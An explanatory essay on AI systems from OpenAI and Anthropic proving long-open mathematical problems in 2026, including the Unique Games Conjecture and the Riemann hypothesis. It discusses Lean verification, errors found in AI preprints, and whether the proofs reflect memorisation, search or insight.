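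Progress then became much faster. OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, the company released hundreds of results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

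OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day and corrected 14 because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints in which a checking tool, OSVerify, found significant mistakes that the company's own review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, but because review can miss such mistakes, the most important results also need computer-checked versions. In the proof language Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

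### The Unique Games Conjecture

The most famous computer science result in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each rule connects two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can try each value for one variable and follow the rules to find the rest.

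This method fails if, say, only 99% of the rules can hold at once, because the solver doesn't know which rules to ignore. The conjecture implies that, with enough possible values, distinguishing such a puzzle from one where at most 1% of the rules can hold at once is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Researchers use it to show that many practical optimisation problems are hard even to approximate.

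OpenAI's model proved this by converting a standard hard problem into puzzles of this kind. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the new ideas in the October release, identifies the main novelty as a "gadget" that labels strings of bits. A certain random disturbance rarely changes a string's label, but any sufficiently rich set of simple tests detects the disturbance at least one time in eight. Barak, Kothari and Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but could not combine them into a full proof, whereas the model kept the tests simple and changed the disturbance.

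Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction as "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes this from messages she sent to Aaronson, her husband, on the day of the release. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers already knew what such a gadget would have to do but had not found this one. The rest of the proof depends on theorems developed over decades.

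Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two doctoral students posted a proof of a weaker, related conjecture on 14 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer had heard rumours of OpenAI's proof three days earlier, so the model probably did not learn its method from that preprint. OpenAI published 475 files of Lean code that cover the full statement and prove the older theorems again from the beginning, so a computer had checked the proof before people understood it. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

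### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the closer its zeros are to this line, the more accurately a simple formula predicts how many primes there are below a given number.

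In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had by then shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. Their real part is therefore at most 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the error in predicting the number of primes below *x* is then at most about *x*^(7/8), compared with about *x*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For *x* = 10¹⁶, these bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the second is a million times smaller.

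On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the full hypothesis. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in number theory. Claude then did much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

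The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. He constructed a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for *m* of them, there can be at most *d*/*m* points. For example, a function of degree 1,000 with ten zeros at each point limits the number of points to 100.

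Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Claude proposed imitating them with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to *X*, the chain has √*X* links, or 1,000 when *X* is a million. The strategy came from existing mathematics, but Claude suggested a surprising way to make it work in a new setting.

Alpöge released the proof as more than 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the accompanying informal description read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously.

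### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, with Claude as the author. The problem concerns linear operators, which generalise matrices. Every matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows and columns maps some smaller space, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true of every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions.

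Claude resolved the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces in the negative by constructing an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The idea of looking for a counterexample was not new, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had found some in other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s. But Hilbert spaces have much more structure, and the earlier constructions had not settled the question there.

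### Did the proofs need novel insight?

The February 2026 report's table of expert opinion lists problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning among those AI cannot solve. The claim about compositional reasoning is no longer true. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has an enormous number of interdependent steps, and a single invalid step would make the Lean version fail.

Whether the proofs contain novel insight depends on how new an idea has to be. The gadget in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, and an expert in the field did not recognise it as a variation on the usual codes. If a person had found it, most mathematicians would credit them with an insight. The quasi-Riemann proof is harder to judge because it introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved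 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Experts had expected that result to need new concepts, so noticing that the old ones were enough was valuable in itself. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador reports this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. The key insight could still be a new connection, the other possibility Tao named.

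The table's claim is therefore out of date, but these results do not mean that AI solves hard problems reliably. Hundreds of successes are little help in estimating the success rate without knowing how many problems the models attempted. OpenAI published statistics on this with the October results.

AI proofs may also use a different mix of ideas from human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites research in which AI proofs relied more on procedures and algebra than on geometric and structural insight. In its own comparison, based on Euclid's *Elements*, AI and human proofs were more likely to differ for propositions with more complex proofs. This is a difference in style, and an algebraic proof can still contain an original idea.

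### What an unsolved problem rules out

The argument against memorisation is that a model must have done something other than recall the answer if it proves a statement nobody had proved before, because the training data contained no proof. If a computer has checked the new proof, the model did not merely produce something that looks like one. Aaronson makes the point sarcastically in the title of his November post, which uses "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that critics use to suggest that language models only stitch together text they have seen.

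A problem can be called open even though someone has solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but it had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, pointed out the mistake. An overlooked solution is a serious concern for obscure questions but far-fetched for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had studied intensively for more than 160 years.

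A more substantial reply is that models recombine known methods. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture. The quasi-Riemann proof also used existing mathematics, and a model that had learned less of it probably could not have found either result. But memorising methods is different from memorising the result. Millions of combinations of known ideas fail, and a model that finds one that works has solved a problem that differs from anything in its training data.

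Gowers also thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. The recombination reply is therefore best understood as a claim about how far models generalise. Models may do very well when existing methods are enough to solve a problem, and less well when a field needs a new theory. The Unique Games gadget suggests that models can construct new objects using existing methods, at least when earlier research has established what the object must do.

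### Search and automatic checking

Zador offers a different explanation, comparing the Riemann proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue searched much further through the possible moves than a person could. A model that has read the literature of every field might similarly try a huge number of arguments and use Lean to reject the ones that fail.

Zador supports the comparison with a map of five computer-checked proofs, two by AI and three by people. The Riemann proof covers 12 of 35 areas of mathematics, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different areas. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the analysis automatically. A proof of 17 million lines also has more opportunities to involve many fields than a short one. More importantly, a map of a finished proof does not show how many failed arguments the model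 tried.

The proof's length is not good evidence of brute force either. A 76,000-line version, about 230 times shorter than the original, appeared within five days, so most of the original length was unnecessary. Computer checks by Michael Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed both versions. Claude's five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem is shorter still, although a short proof can also come from a long search.

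Search played a part in some results. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) describes a system in which copies of an unreleased Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them, while other copies supervised. Turturean chose the problem, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and built the software that organised the work. Lean then checked the finished proof.

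But search works only if the suggestions are good. Suppose a proof has 100 steps with ten plausible options at each, only one of which is right. Choosing at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so a checker would effectively never receive a correct proof. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰), which is manageable if a program can check each one. Automatic checking can therefore make an unreliable reasoner much more successful, but it cannot replace the ability to choose promising steps.

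OpenAI's figures also suggest that the searches often used little computing power. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power for a result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Some proofs may have taken far more, and the average may leave out failed attempts. Still, three hours is short for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years. Lean was probably not essential to every search, since OpenAI released many results without a Lean version.

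Even if the models found the 2026 proofs mostly by search, that would not support the memorisation account. Deep Blue also relied on search, and it did not beat Kasparov by recalling his games. A sceptic who explains the proofs by search accepts that the models can solve new problems, and is disputing whether the process should be called reasoning or insight.

### From checkable problems to open-ended work

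Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that success in mathematics may not carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three worked on the February 2026 report, Kapoor and Bommasani as writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their argument does not depend on dismissing the results in mathematics.

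The October release provides some direct evidence, because the model that found the proofs also had to explain them. Explaining a proof well is an open-ended task, and Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It mentioned earlier work without saying why that work applied, and many citations were irrelevant. The system had solved one of the hardest problems in the field but failed at something a good doctoral student can do. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition of future papers, and the company may simply have put little effort into this part of the task.

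Models are also less dependable when they judge mathematics without a formal checker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof about two ways of building a basis in representation theory, then repaired it after OSVerify found a major error. ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the repaired version three more times and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. In a different project, leading models found no error in twelve rounds of checks on an early draft about the Manin constant, a number from the study of elliptic curves.

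Scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest the opposite, since they rose across more than 100 subjects and not only in mathematics. But its questions have definite answers, so the scores are better evidence that gains spread between subjects than that they spread to open-ended work. Mathematicians also chose nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and had spent decades working out why they mattered. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. People would still decide which questions are worth asking, and the proofs of 2026 did not test whether models could do that.
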